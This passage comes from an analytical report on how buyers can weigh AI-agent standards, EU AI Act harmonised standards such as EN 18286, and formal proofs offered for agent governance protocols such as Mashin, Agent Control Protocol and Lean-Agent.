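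The evidence from real software is less settled. The introduction reports 42 tests that confirmed violations, but a later passage describes this testing as ongoing, with specific findings withheld until developers have been told. The models are also small, with two or three agents each, and cover particular versions of protocols that change quickly.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and the objections nobody acted on

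A recognised procedure can still produce a bad standard. Dual_EC_DRBG was a method for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote and promoted it. ISO and IEC included it in a standard in 2005, and NIST followed in 2006.

The method uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s. The software computes sQ and publishes most of its x-coordinate as random output. It then computes sP, whose x-coordinate becomes the next secret. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d such that P = dQ. That person can recover sQ from the output by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing bits, and then multiply by d:

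d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This gives the next secret, and with it all the later output. The calculation is infeasible without d. The published standards did not show how the NSA had chosen the points, so users couldn't rule out that it had kept d, though nobody has publicly proved that it did.

Researchers warned of the problem several times. In 2005 two researchers at the company Certicom, one of whom took part in the American committee's work, applied for a patent that described the trapdoor. In early 2006 the cryptographer Kristian Gjøsteen showed that the output was measurably less random than it should be. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the trapdoor in a public talk in 2007. NIST advised against using the method only in 2013, after newspapers reported on NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden, and removed it from its draft guidance the following year.

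Publishing the text helped, because outsiders could not have found the flaw without reading it. But NIST relied on the NSA's expertise and did not act on the outsiders' findings. The expert panel that reviewed the case told NIST to strengthen its own cryptographic staff. A buyer can therefore learn more from how a committee answered the hardest objections than from how many comments it received.

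### OOXML and the price of speed

Office Open XML (OOXML) is the file format behind modern Word and Excel documents. Microsoft took it to Ecma International, an industry standards body, which approved it in December 2006 and sent it to ISO and IEC for fast-tracking. A fast-tracked document skips the early drafting stages and goes almost directly to a vote. That makes sense for a mature text, but OOXML ran to about 6,000 pages and national bodies had five months to vote, so a reviewer would have had to read about 40 pages a day to get through all of it.

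The first vote failed in September 2007. Only 53% of the participating members that voted were in favour, short of the required two-thirds, and 26% of all votes were against, just over the 25% limit. In Sweden, a Microsoft employee had offered business partners marketing support if they joined the national committee and backed the format. The Swedish standards institute annulled its vote, saying that one participant had voted more than once.

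National bodies also sent thousands of comments, and Ecma drafted about a thousand responses. Delegates met in Geneva in February 2008 to consider the responses. Over five eight-hour days, they had about two and a half minutes for each one, and they settled most in a single vote without discussion. Several countries then changed their position, and the standard passed with 75% of participating members in favour. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, but ISO and IEC rejected the appeals.

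The rules had some effect, since the first vote stopped the standard and led to many corrections. But they didn't give reviewers enough time, and they couldn't stop a company from encouraging its partners to join national committees. An ISO number is weaker evidence of review on a fast-tracked document than on one that went through every stage.

### Who writes Europe's AI standards

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. It drafts harmonised standards for the EU AI Act, and companies that follow these standards can gain a presumption of conformity with the law. Its members therefore have more influence than most people who write technical standards.

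Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21. Euronews (2025) reported that 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55% of the total. Civil society had 9%. If companies count as a single interest, their 38% share alone would exceed ANSI's benchmark for safety standards. But ANSI's rules don't apply in Europe, and companies that buy AI may want different things from companies that sell it.

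The European Commission gave a different count in its reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. The two counts may differ partly because a self-employed consultant could be an "independent" in one and a consultancy in the other. Outsiders can't resolve the difference because the questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login, and the platform's membership list shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

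The complaint is also about secrecy. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies that take part, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who said what. Anyone can comment during a public enquiry, but only once the draft is finished. The European Disability Forum told the EESC, an EU advisory body, that cost and poor accessibility also keep civil society groups out of standards work (EESC, 2026).

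The Commission's defence is partly reasonable, because writing these standards takes technical knowledge that industry has, and private companies will be their main users. The Commission also says that its conflict-of-interest rules for expert groups would exclude companies that provide AI systems, but publishing each expert's employer would not exclude anyone. The IETF puts its drafts, minutes and mailing lists online, and large companies still take part. CEN and CENELEC have a commercial reason to publish less, because their members sell the finished standards, while IETF documents are free.

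Societal groups also take part in JTC 21. A small-business association leads the working group on risk management and quality management, a consumer organisation has experts in every working group, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the group on inclusiveness. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers. In February 2025 Commission staff reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements.

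Outside scrutiny seems to have changed how the Commission describes its role. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the standards bodies' content or how they produced it. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it accepted responsibility for "detailed monitoring" of the process.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She found that the Commission reviews the standards meaningfully before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct, so the finding does not settle whether JTC 21's membership is balanced. Anjinho had also noted that the EU's top court has required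 access to finished harmonised standards but has not ruled on access to minutes or participant lists (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

The rules may change because the Commission has proposed a new regulation on standardisation. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists new transparency and inclusivity requirements in the proposal.

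### The case for private standards

The best argument against relying on recognised bodies alone is that they are slow. The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023. When it replied to the Ombudsman almost three years later, it had not yet cited any harmonised standards for the AI Act, and it said the delay concerned it. Adach, whose organisation promotes open technology, also says the current EU system adapts poorly to fast-moving software.

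AIUC makes quarterly revisions, so it could add a test for a new kind of attack while an ISO committee was still voting on whether to start work. A private author can also be more specific, since a committee of companies with competing products might never agree on rules as detailed as Fernandez's. Private documents can later become official standards. Adobe published the PDF format in 1993 and controlled it for 15 years before ISO adopted it.

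Frequent revision has drawbacks for buyers. Two suppliers certified six months apart may have met different versions of AIUC-1, and outsiders have little time to examine each revision before the next. The publisher of a quarterly standard could still release its proposed changes, the comments it received and its replies. This would slow the publisher by a few weeks, but buyers could then see whether anyone had pointed out the two $300 refunds.

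### What NIST has produced for agents

NIST is the most obvious candidate to provide an official alternative in the United States. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, launched on 17 February 2026, sets out a plan to support "industry-led" standards and open protocols through meetings and gap analyses. It also lists US technological dominance among its aims, so NIST is promoting the industry as well as helping to set its rules.

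The early work was mostly consultation. NIST (2026) asked for information on agent security by 9 March and for comments on a paper about agent identity and authorisation by 2 April. It also planned listening sessions from April, which the law firm Pillsbury says would cover financial services, health care and education.

NIST's cybersecurity staff later published related documents, though it is unclear whether they belong to the initiative. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argued for a strong identity foundation for agents, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October. On 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, with a focus on agents, and invited comments until 18 December.

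None of these documents sets requirements that an agent can pass or fail, so a buyer cannot yet ask for a certificate based on them. The taxonomy may be useful soonest, because a buyer could ask a supplier to list, in NIST's terms, the attacks its tests covered. However, the draft includes no standard for how well an agent should withstand those attacks.

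## What it means to cover a regulation

Publishers can make a private standard seem authoritative by linking it to a law, even if the standard never went through a recognised procedure. They may say that it "covers" the EU AI Act, or that products built to it are "aligned with" the Act. Neither phrase has a fixed legal meaning, and publishers use them for anything from a shared definition to a decision published in the EU's Official Journal.

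### Four meanings of "covers"

Suppose a company sells an agent that ranks job applicants. The Act classes most AI for hiring as high-risk, and Article 14 requires the provider to design such a system so that people can oversee it. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the temptation to over-trust it, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. A publisher could say that its standard covers Article 14 on any of these grounds:

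| Ground for the claim | What the publisher has done | What a buyer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Used "human oversight" in the Act's sense | The two documents discuss the same subject |
| Crosswalk by topic | Put Article 14 beside a control, such as a recruiter approving each rejection | The control may help with part of the duty |
| Clause-by-clause match | Listed all five abilities with evidence for each, such as a trial in which recruiters had to catch bad rankings | The agent probably meets the duty, if the evidence is good |
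| Legal recognition | Written a standard to which a law gives a stated effect | Regulators must give it that effect, and no more |

Legal recognition doesn't improve the evidence. A legislature can recognise a mediocre standard, and one that carefully matches the regulation clause by clause may have no special legal status. An employer who wants recruiters to stay in control of the agent should care most about the trial, while the provider's lawyers may care more about recognition.

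### What one row can establish

Most published claims of coverage are crosswalks, or mappings by topic. For example, *AAGATE* (Huang et al., 2025) describes software for governing AI agents while they run and maps it to NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. For the framework's "Measure" function, the paper uses two methods for scoring and prioritising security vulnerabilities.

NIST divides Measure into 22 outcomes. Several concern security or safety, but others concern privacy, fairness and the environmental impact of training a model. A vulnerability score is little evidence of whether an agent treats applicants fairly. Even for security, the match shows only that the design provides for scores. A buyer would still need to know whether anyone scored the agent being sold, and whether anyone fixed it after a bad score.

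Crosswalks can also go out of date. *EU AI Act* (Saxton, 2026) compares the self-published AI Adoption Controls Framework with 31 items from the Act and counts 17 as met directly, 13 as met in part and one as out of scope. Saxton is more open than many publishers about how the table was made. AI helped to draft it on 9 November 2026, and Saxton reviewed it the next day. The table gives a confidence rating for each item, and 26 are rated "high".

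One row describes Article 4 as a duty to make sure that staff are sufficiently AI literate. But in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened that duty, and companies now only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. The error is probably harmless, because a company that meets the old duty should also meet the new one. If the law had become stricter, the same error would have left a gap, and readers would have had no warning because the page lists its last check as 10 November. Publishers can avoid such errors fairly easily by consulting the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which sets out the whole Act with additions in green and deletions in red.

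A row can also accurately match a supplier's control to an article whose duty falls on a different company. The Act requires an employer that uses a high-risk ranking agent to assign oversight of the agent to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The supplier's certificate can't show that the employer has done this, however well the supplier's controls match the article.

### How a European standard gains legal force

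Article 40 of the AI Act offers legal recognition at the end of a long procedure. EN 18286, a standard on quality management for providers of AI systems, was the first standard for the Act to complete it:

1. **Request.** The Commission asked the European standards bodies for AI standards in May 2023, and later revised the request.
2. **Drafting.** The joint committee JTC 21 wrote a draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), which went out to national bodies for comment in October 2025.
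3. **Vote.** The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC approved the standard that month and announced its publication in July.
4. **Assessment.** The Commission checked whether the text satisfied the legal requirements it was meant to cover.
5. **Citation.** The Commission published the standard's reference in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. Digital Policy Alert (2026) dates the legal effect to 14 October 2026.
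6. **Presumption.** Authorities must now presume that a provider that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers, unless someone shows otherwise.

Private organisations write these standards, and Tretow (2026) explains that only publication in the Official Journal gives them practical force in the EU market. The EU's Standardisation Regulation requires the Commission to publish the reference of a satisfactory standard. The proposal that Adach discusses would repeal and replace that regulation.

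Descriptions of EN 18286 from before 14 October are out of date on this point. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) expects citation "later in 2026", and iTeh's sales page still lists the standard as "Not Harmonized". That term is also confusing because, in EU law, a standard is harmonised once a European body adopts it at the Commission's request, whether or not the Commission has cited it yet. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) was therefore right to call EN 18286 harmonised in July, but a provider that followed the standard then gained no presumption. A buyer should look for the citation and any restriction the Commission attached to it.

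Article 40 also limits the presumption to the requirements that the standard covers, so a provider can't use a quality-management standard to show that its training data are representative. The European Ombudsman suggests a broader effect when it describes manufacturers that rely on cited standards as automatically compliant with the corresponding legislation.

Another difficulty with EN 18286 is that the wording of the European Commission's standardisation request doesn't support a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which obliges providers to have a quality management system. The request ties the presumption to Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the AI system, such as accuracy and human oversight. However, CEN-CENELEC presents the standard as a clearer route to showing conformity with Article 17, and the Commission would have had little reason to cite it if the citation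 had no effect. A provider that plans to rely on a presumption for Article 17 should get its lawyers to confirm it from the citing decision, the amended Act and the annex in which the standard lists the legal requirements it covers.

### What EN 18286 adds to ISO/IEC 42001

The Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001 under the Act, so a certificate for it creates no presumption of conformity. A regulator may still accept the certificate as evidence that a company manages AI in an orderly way.

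Article 17 lists 13 things a provider's quality management system must include. In a webinar on the new standard, BSI (2026) compared several of them with ISO/IEC 42001. The table shows BSI's comparison alongside the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, whose clause numbers changed before publication.

| Element of Article 17 | ISO/IEC 42001, according to BSI | Draft EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy for complying with the Act | Nothing | A documented strategy for each applicable requirement |
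| Design, verification and validation of each system | Requirements for processes, with a choice of controls | Clauses on design, verification and validation |
| Data management | Controls that the organisation may select | A clause on data management |
| Monitoring after release | A review of the organisation's performance | A clause on post-market monitoring |
| Reporting serious incidents | Nothing | A clause on reporting serious incidents |
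| Communication with authorities | Nothing | A clause on communication |

BSI sells audits and training, so it benefits if companies conclude that they need both standards. Its verdict of "nothing" for incident reporting is also a little harsh. One reference control in ISO/IEC 42001 covers a plan for telling users about incidents, and another covers working out what the organisation must report to interested parties. But a company can opt out of either control, and neither sets a deadline.

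Article 73 of the Act requires a provider to report a serious incident to the authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Suppose the applicant-ranking agent starts rejecting every candidate over 50, in breach of the law against age discrimination. Its provider could hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and follow its incident plan exactly by emailing its customers 20 days after learning of the problem, but by then it would already be five days late in reporting to the authorities.

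The two standards also have different aims. The draft of EN 18286 defines quality as fulfilling regulatory requirements, including protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the risk criteria to the company. An annex to the draft provides a crosswalk that matches the clauses of the two standards by topic. This can help a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate reuse its paperwork instead of starting again, but it can't show that the paperwork is sufficient.

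EN 18286 leaves a large part of the Act to other documents. Under the draft, a provider must choose how to meet each requirement for the AI system itself. It can use a cited standard, a specification adopted by the Commission, some other standard or its own technical solution. In the draft's example, a company that makes AI fall detectors relies on a method it developed internally. That company could conform to EN 18286 even if its method were poor, provided that it selected, documented and checked the method as the standard requires. The provider also decides which of its AI systems the quality management system covers, so buyers have to check the scope here too.

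### When a provider may assess itself

Many high-risk systems will never face an outside assessor. Article 43 sets the assessment procedure mainly by the type of system. For most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring, education and credit scoring, the provider follows Annex VI and assesses itself. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, uses its technical documentation to check that the system meets the requirements, and confirms that its design process and its monitoring after release match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. The maker of the applicant-ranking agent can do this even if it uses no harmonised standard.

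The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as facial recognition. The provider can choose self-assessment only if it has applied cited harmonised standards, or the Commission's common specifications, in full. Otherwise it must follow Annex VII, under which a notified body (an outside assessor) audits the quality management system and examines the technical documentation. The notified body can also ask for more evidence or run its own tests on the system, and it carries out periodic audits after issuing a certificate. Applying EN 18286 alone doesn't qualify a provider for self-assessment, because the standard doesn't set the technical requirements for accuracy, data or human oversight. Biometric providers will need notified bodies until the Commission cites standards for those requirements or adopts specifications of its own.

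AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as a safety component in a lift, generally goes through the assessment those rules require, which often involves a notified body. The provider of any high-risk system must repeat the assessment after making a substantial modification. Changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider planned and documented them at the first assessment. A supplier that intends to swap its agent's underlying model every few months has a strong reason to plan for those swaps early.

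None of these procedures applies to the shop's refund agent unless it also performs a high-risk function. The Act does require the agent's provider to make sure customers know they are dealing with AI. A supplier that advertises such an agent as meeting the high-risk requirements may have done useful work, but the Act doesn't require the agent to meet them.

The duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Most were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to its recitals, the delay was partly due to late standards and to member states that were slow to set up their assessment systems. EN 18286 gained legal effect more than a year before providers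 must have the quality management system it describes. A supplier that follows the standard now is preparing early and can't yet cite any regulator's experience of enforcing Article 17.

### A trading rule, duty by duty

The paper that introduced the Lean-Agent Protocol makes a much stronger claim than most crosswalks. The protocol lets a financial agent act only if software can prove that the action satisfies rules written in formal logic, and the paper describes this design as "directly satisfying" US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 15c3-5. The SEC adopted that rule in 2010 for brokers and dealers that have direct access to stock exchanges or give it to customers. Checking each order could meet some of the rule's requirements.

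| Duty under Rule 15c3-5 | Could a check on each order meet it? | What else the broker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reject orders that would break credit or capital limits in total | Yes, with correct running totals | People to set suitable limits |
| Reject orders with abnormal prices or sizes, and apparent duplicates | Yes, with a record of recent orders | People to decide what is abnormal |
| Block trades in securities that a customer may not trade | Yes, with an accurate list | Staff to keep the list current |
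| Block orders that break other rules applying before entry | Partly, where the rule is precise enough to write as code | Lawyers to interpret the rest |
| Limit access to approved people and accounts | Partly | Staff to approve users and remove them |
| Send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades | No | A reporting system and people to read the reports |
| Keep the controls under the broker's direct and exclusive control, with a narrow exception | No | Ownership of settings, and suitable contracts |
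| Document the controls and supervisory procedures, and keep the records | No, though logs would help | Written procedures and an archive |
| Review the controls at least once a year and fix problems promptly | No | Reviewers with authority to order changes |
| Have the chief executive certify compliance every year | No | The chief executive |

The check could mostly cover three of the ten duties and partly cover two others. The other five depend on people, records or control of the system. The rule also applies to the broker, so software alone cannot satisfy it.

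Even the first duty is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose a customer has a limit of $1 million and no open positions, and an agent submits two orders of $600,000 at the same moment. If the software checks both orders before it updates the total, each order is within the limit and each proof is correct, but the customer ends up $200,000 over the limit. The software has to reserve the first $600,000 before it checks the second order. It must also count orders that reach the market through any other system.

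The SEC's first case under the rule shows why running totals matter. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC found that Knight had not linked its accounts to a capital limit for the whole firm, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty in 2013.

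A check with correct totals could have stopped most of those trades, so the Lean-Agent design addresses a real danger. But the SEC also faulted how Knight tested and installed new code, its written emergency guidance for staff, and its annual review of controls. Proofs about individual orders would not have fixed any of these failings.

The rule's wording also limits what a proof can establish. The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" and limits that are "appropriate", and the SEC judges both in light of the broker's business. Software could perfectly enforce a $10 billion limit for a small retail customer, but that limit would be plainly inappropriate. A narrower claim would be defensible: the protocol's design can enforce several of the rule's controls on orders if the broker supplies sound limits and accurate data.

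### US state laws that reward following a framework

Some US states give companies a legal benefit for following a recognised framework, usually a defence they can use after something has gone wrong. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans certain practices, such as deploying AI that intentionally encourages self-harm. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk-management profile for generative AI or another nationally or internationally recognised AI risk-management framework.

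ISO/IEC 42001 has a good claim to be such a framework. AIUC-1's claim would be weaker, though the AICPA's endorsement might help, and a protocol with a single author would probably not qualify. A certificate alone would not be enough, because the company's own review must have found the violation. The Texas law gives the same protection to a company that finds the violation through adversarial testing, even if it follows no framework. Regular testing may therefore be the more dependable defence for an agent supplier.

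Ohio's Data Protection Act, in effect since November 2018, covers cybersecurity in general, but it could matter to a company whose AI agent leaks customer data. When customers sue over poor security, the company has a defence if it maintained and followed a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a framework named in the statute. The list includes NIST's cybersecurity framework and the ISO/IEC 27000 family of security standards, but not ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1. The company doesn't need a certificate, but it has to prove that it followed the programme. When the publisher of a listed framework revises it, the company has a year to conform to the new version.

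Colorado's 2024 AI Act went further than either law by naming ISO/IEC 42001 as one basis for a defence. Legislators postponed the Act in 2025, before it took effect. A supplier that still cites the Colorado defence should be able to point to it in the current statute.

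## What a formal proof about an agent protocol establishes

The Lean-Agent paper bases its claim about an SEC rule on formal proof, and publishers of other agent protocols also offer proofs as evidence. A computer can check every step of such a proof, so buyers rarely need to question whether it is correct. They will find it harder to determine what the proof is about and whether the product matches it.

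### The parts of a proof claim

Suppose the supplier of the refund agent wants to prove that the agent never pays more than $500 without a person's approval. The supplier starts with a formal specification, which is a mathematical statement of what the system must do:

for every refund r: if amount(r) > 500, then approved(r)

The supplier then builds a model, a mathematical description of the system that leaves out most of its detail. The proof also relies on assumptions that it does not establish. A program called a checker confirms that the specification follows from the model and the assumptions. Something also has to connect the model to the software that pays customers.

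| Part | In the refund example | How the claim could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Formal specification | The rule above | A customer asks for two refunds of $300 |
| Model | Refunds, amounts and approvals | The real agent can also issue store credit |
| Assumptions | Only managers can record an approval | The agent has a manager's password |
| Checker | A program that checks the proof | A fault in the program lets a bad proof through |
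| Link to running code | Tests that compare the software with the model | An update changes the software but not the model |

A better specification would limit the total refunded on each order. Checking the first proof could not have revealed the need for this limit, because the proof was correct.

The two main kinds of checker are proof assistants and model checkers. A proof assistant, such as Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, checks a written argument step by step, and the argument can cover infinitely many cases. A model checker needs no written argument, but it searches the model's states one by one, so its user usually has to keep the model small.

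The proof checker is usually the smallest risk for a buyer. *What the Proofs Assume*, by the developers of seL4 (an operating-system kernel with a well-known correctness proof), says the proof's assumptions are "much more likely to cause problems" than the proof itself.

### Mashin's safety theorem

The company Mashin makes a system for running AI workflows. *Mechanized Foundations of Structural Governance* (McCann, 2026) reports 454 theorems about the system, all checked in Rocq. In Mashin's design, an AI program can't act on the outside world directly. It issues a request, for example to call a web service, and a wrapper runs four checks. If all four pass, the wrapper carries out the request and records it. If any check fails, the program loops forever without doing anything.

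The main theorem is that, in the model, no program run through the wrapper can act on the outside world before a governance event, such as one of the checks, has taken place. This safety property uses a flag that starts as false. A governance event sets the flag to true, and the program may perform input or output only while the flag is true.

This rules out the serious design fault of a program acting without going through any check. But the property is weaker than it may seem, because the flag becomes true whatever answer the check gives and never returns to false.

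| What a program does | Does it have the safety property? |
|---|---|
| Pays a refund without any check | No |
| Runs a check, gets "yes" and pays | Yes |
| Runs a check, gets "no" and pays anyway | Yes |
| Runs one check, then pays 100 refunds | Yes |
| Does nothing, forever | Yes |

Mashin's wrapper is stricter than the theorem requires. It runs its checks before every action and stops after a refusal, so it wouldn't allow the third or fourth program. McCann separately proves that if the specified interpreter denies a request, that request leads to no input or output. But if a programmer accidentally made the wrapper ignore refusals, the main theorem would still be true, so a buyer can't rely on that theorem to rule out the mistake.

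The theorem also doesn't show that the checks apply the right policy. A shop could install a check that approves every refund, and its agent would still have the safety property. McCann's companion paper, *Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures* (2026), analyses a version of the system in which every check returns "yes", to show that the wrapper doesn't change the results of programs it permits. That result is useful to a customer who fears that governance will break working software, but it doesn't show whether the policy is good.

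### What the other theorems add

Another of Mashin's headline results, the Governance Invariance Theorem, concerns programs that supervise other programs. One program may monitor a second, a third may monitor the first, and so on. Under the theorem, governance holds at every level of supervision.

The proof is very short because McCann defines a program at level n as a program, whatever n is, so a theorem about all programs already covers every level. A company could similarly define a "level-seven employee" as an employee and then prove that its staff rules apply at level seven. McCann writes that the architecture was built so that the result "would be trivial to prove", and argues that a complicated proof would have pointed to a flaw in the design. This is a reasonable defence of the design, since engineers can more easily trust a system that treats every level alike. But the theorem gives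 a buyer almost no evidence beyond what the main safety theorem already provides.

The total of 454 is also a poor guide to how much McCann proved. The paper classes only 30 theorems as core results, and its breakdowns add up to 548, not 454. One theorem in the companion paper is that combining two yes-or-no policies with "and" gives either yes or no, which is true of any yes-or-no rule. Two of the five headline results are proved only on paper, so Rocq has not checked them.

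McCann reports "zero admitted lemmas", which means that every lemma has a proof. Those proofs can still rest on axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. For example, Mashin's log uses hashes, short codes computed from each entry, to reveal tampering, and McCann assumes that different inputs always produce different hashes. Real hash functions can't guarantee this, because they turn unlimited possible inputs into codes of a fixed length. The assumption is reasonable because finding two inputs with the same hash is so hard in practice, but a buyer should still be able to see it in a list of axioms.

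### How Mashin links the model to its software

For a buyer, the tests may be the most useful part of McCann's paper. McCann translated the Rocq specification into a 148-line program, generated random sequences of requests and permissions, and compared the program's decisions with those of Mashin's software. The tests covered seven properties, with at least 10,000 random inputs each. McCann reports no disagreements after fixing one bug.

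The bug appeared on the 188th input. The specification allowed a command, but the software refused it because two of its parts used different names for the same permission. Each part worked correctly by itself, which is why earlier tests had missed the problem. The software was too strict, so the bug would have annoyed users without endangering them. A mismatch that let through a forbidden command would have been much worse, and the same kind of test could find it.

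The paper is inconsistent about what these tests covered. Most of it describes a comparison with the software that Mashin runs, but its limitations section says the tests used a reference program and "not the BEAM runtime directly" (BEAM is the platform Mashin's software runs on). The bug was in the software's own list of permissions, so the tests must have reached at least some of the real code. A buyer should ask Mashin which parts of that code were tested.

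McCann claims "the same evidentiary standard" for Mashin as for seL4, which is too generous because the seL4 proof reaches the kernel's C code and, for some processors, the binary code that runs. The companion paper more carefully states that its theorems are not "end-to-end guarantees about compiled binaries". McCann also reports that the component that makes Mashin's governance decisions is generated from the proved Rocq code. This would be a stronger link than random testing, though a buyer would still have to trust the translation and everything that runs around that component.

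### Agent Control Protocol and its bounds

Fernandez used a model checker for Agent Control Protocol, so the results apply to a finite model. The model has 11 invariants, which are rules that must hold in every state, and four temporal properties, which concern how events unfold. One temporal property is that an agent that keeps sending too many requests will eventually be refused.

Some of these rules follow almost directly from the model's definitions. In the basic model, a financial action scores 35 points and a sensitive resource adds 15. The protocol approves requests that score below 40, refuses those that score 70 or more, and escalates the rest. A financial action on a sensitive resource scores 50, so someone has to review it. One invariant is that every approved request scored 39 or less, which restates the approval rule for whole-number scores. It is still worth checking because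 a later change to the model could break it. But the check can't show that 35 is the right score for a financial action. The model doesn't include transfer amounts, so a $5 transfer and a $5 million transfer from the same kind of account get the same score.

The search also has bounds, which limit how many agents, log entries and time steps the model can contain. The largest runs were:

| Agents | Maximum log entries | Distinct states | Result |
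|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7 | 3,147,864 | The search finished, and all 11 invariants and four temporal properties held |
| Two | 6 | 27,648,560 | All 11 invariants held, but the checker reported a temporal violation |
| Two | 11 | 4,294,930,695 | No invariant failed before the disk filled up and the search stopped |

The paper's abstract highlights a search of 4.29 billion states, but that search ended before covering every state within its bounds. The one-agent search covered far fewer states but left none unexplored, so its result is more definite for its small model.

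Fernandez attributes the temporal violation to the log's six-entry limit. An agent has to make four requests before the protocol treats it as abusive. If two agents make three requests each, the log fills and the model stops before either agent is refused. The explanation is plausible, but the checker ran out of memory before producing an example. The longer log was meant to remove the problem, but that search ended before settling the temporal properties. Fernandez says the question remains open for two agents.

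A bounded search limited to two agents and 11 log entries can't find a fault that appears only with a third agent or a twelfth entry. If a version of the protocol cleared every agent's history after 1,000 entries, an agent it had been refusing would then have a clean record, and the search would miss this. Still, many design faults show up with two agents and a few steps, so a bounded search is well worth doing.

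The model also leaves out the two parts of the protocol's risk formula that deal with context and history, for which Fernandez relies on tests. The 73 test vectors help link the specification to the software, but they are only examples. The project lists just five further vectors for sequences of requests, although controlling sequences is the protocol's main purpose. The protocol also depends on an accurate history, and Fernandez acknowledges that its guarantees fail if someone with access deletes that history. The paper also reports limits against informed adversaries.

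In the appendix on model checking, Fernandez describes the result as model checking of selected properties within bounds and avoids the phrase "formally verified". A supplier that uses the protocol should describe the result the same way.

### Lean-Agent and the 10% rule

Unlike the other two, the Lean-Agent Protocol has an AI model write the formal specification. In the design described in *Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026), a compliance officer would write a rule in English, and Aristotle, an AI model made by Harmonic, would translate it into Lean. Lean would then check each order that a trading agent proposes against the translated rule.

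One of Rashie's example rules is "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital". Consider a firm that starts the day with $100 million and an agent that proposes eleven orders of $9 million each. There are at least three ways to formalise the rule:

| Formal version of the rule | Orders approved | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Each order is at most 10% of the capital at the start of the day | 11 | $99 million |
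| Each order is at most 10% of the capital still available | 2 | $18 million |
| All of the day's orders together are at most 10% of the capital at the start of the day | 1 | $9 million |

Under the first version, every order is 9% of the firm's capital, so Lean can correctly prove that each one complies, even though together they commit 99% of the capital. Under the second version, the third order fails because $9 million is about 11% of the remaining $82 million.

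Lean would accept any of these versions, and it can't check which one the officer meant. The first may even be right, since a limit on each order is a sensible way to catch typing errors, and a firm that could trade only 10% of its capital in a day might find it hard to do business. Only someone who knows the purpose of the rule can choose between them.

Rashie is right that Aristotle's output is correct relative to the formalised statement, but wrong to conclude that this effectively removes the risk of "hallucinated compliance". The paper's evidence comes from mathematics, where Aristotle sometimes confused a strictly decreasing sequence with a weakly decreasing one and corrected the error after Lean rejected the proof. There, the theorem is fixed, so a misunderstanding tends to make the proof fail. But a trading rule that is misread when it is formalised is still a valid rule, so Lean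 won't reject it for differing from the original.

Contradictory rules are another danger. According to Rashie, the system stores translated policies as axioms, among other things, and Aristotle repairs any logical inconsistencies. But Lean doesn't check whether axioms contradict each other. Suppose one document sets a client's limit at $1 million, another sets it at $2 million, and both become axioms. Together they imply that one million equals two million, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Lean would then accept a proof that a $50 million order is within the client's limit.

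Rashie's plan includes a way to measure translation errors. In the first phase, the system would only observe, and the firm would compare the system's judgments with those of human compliance staff. This is a sensible test, but the error rate will be unknown until the firm runs it. A buyer who sees the results should check whether the comparison included sequences of orders, because a reviewer who looked at the eleven $9 million orders one at a time would agree with the software on each.

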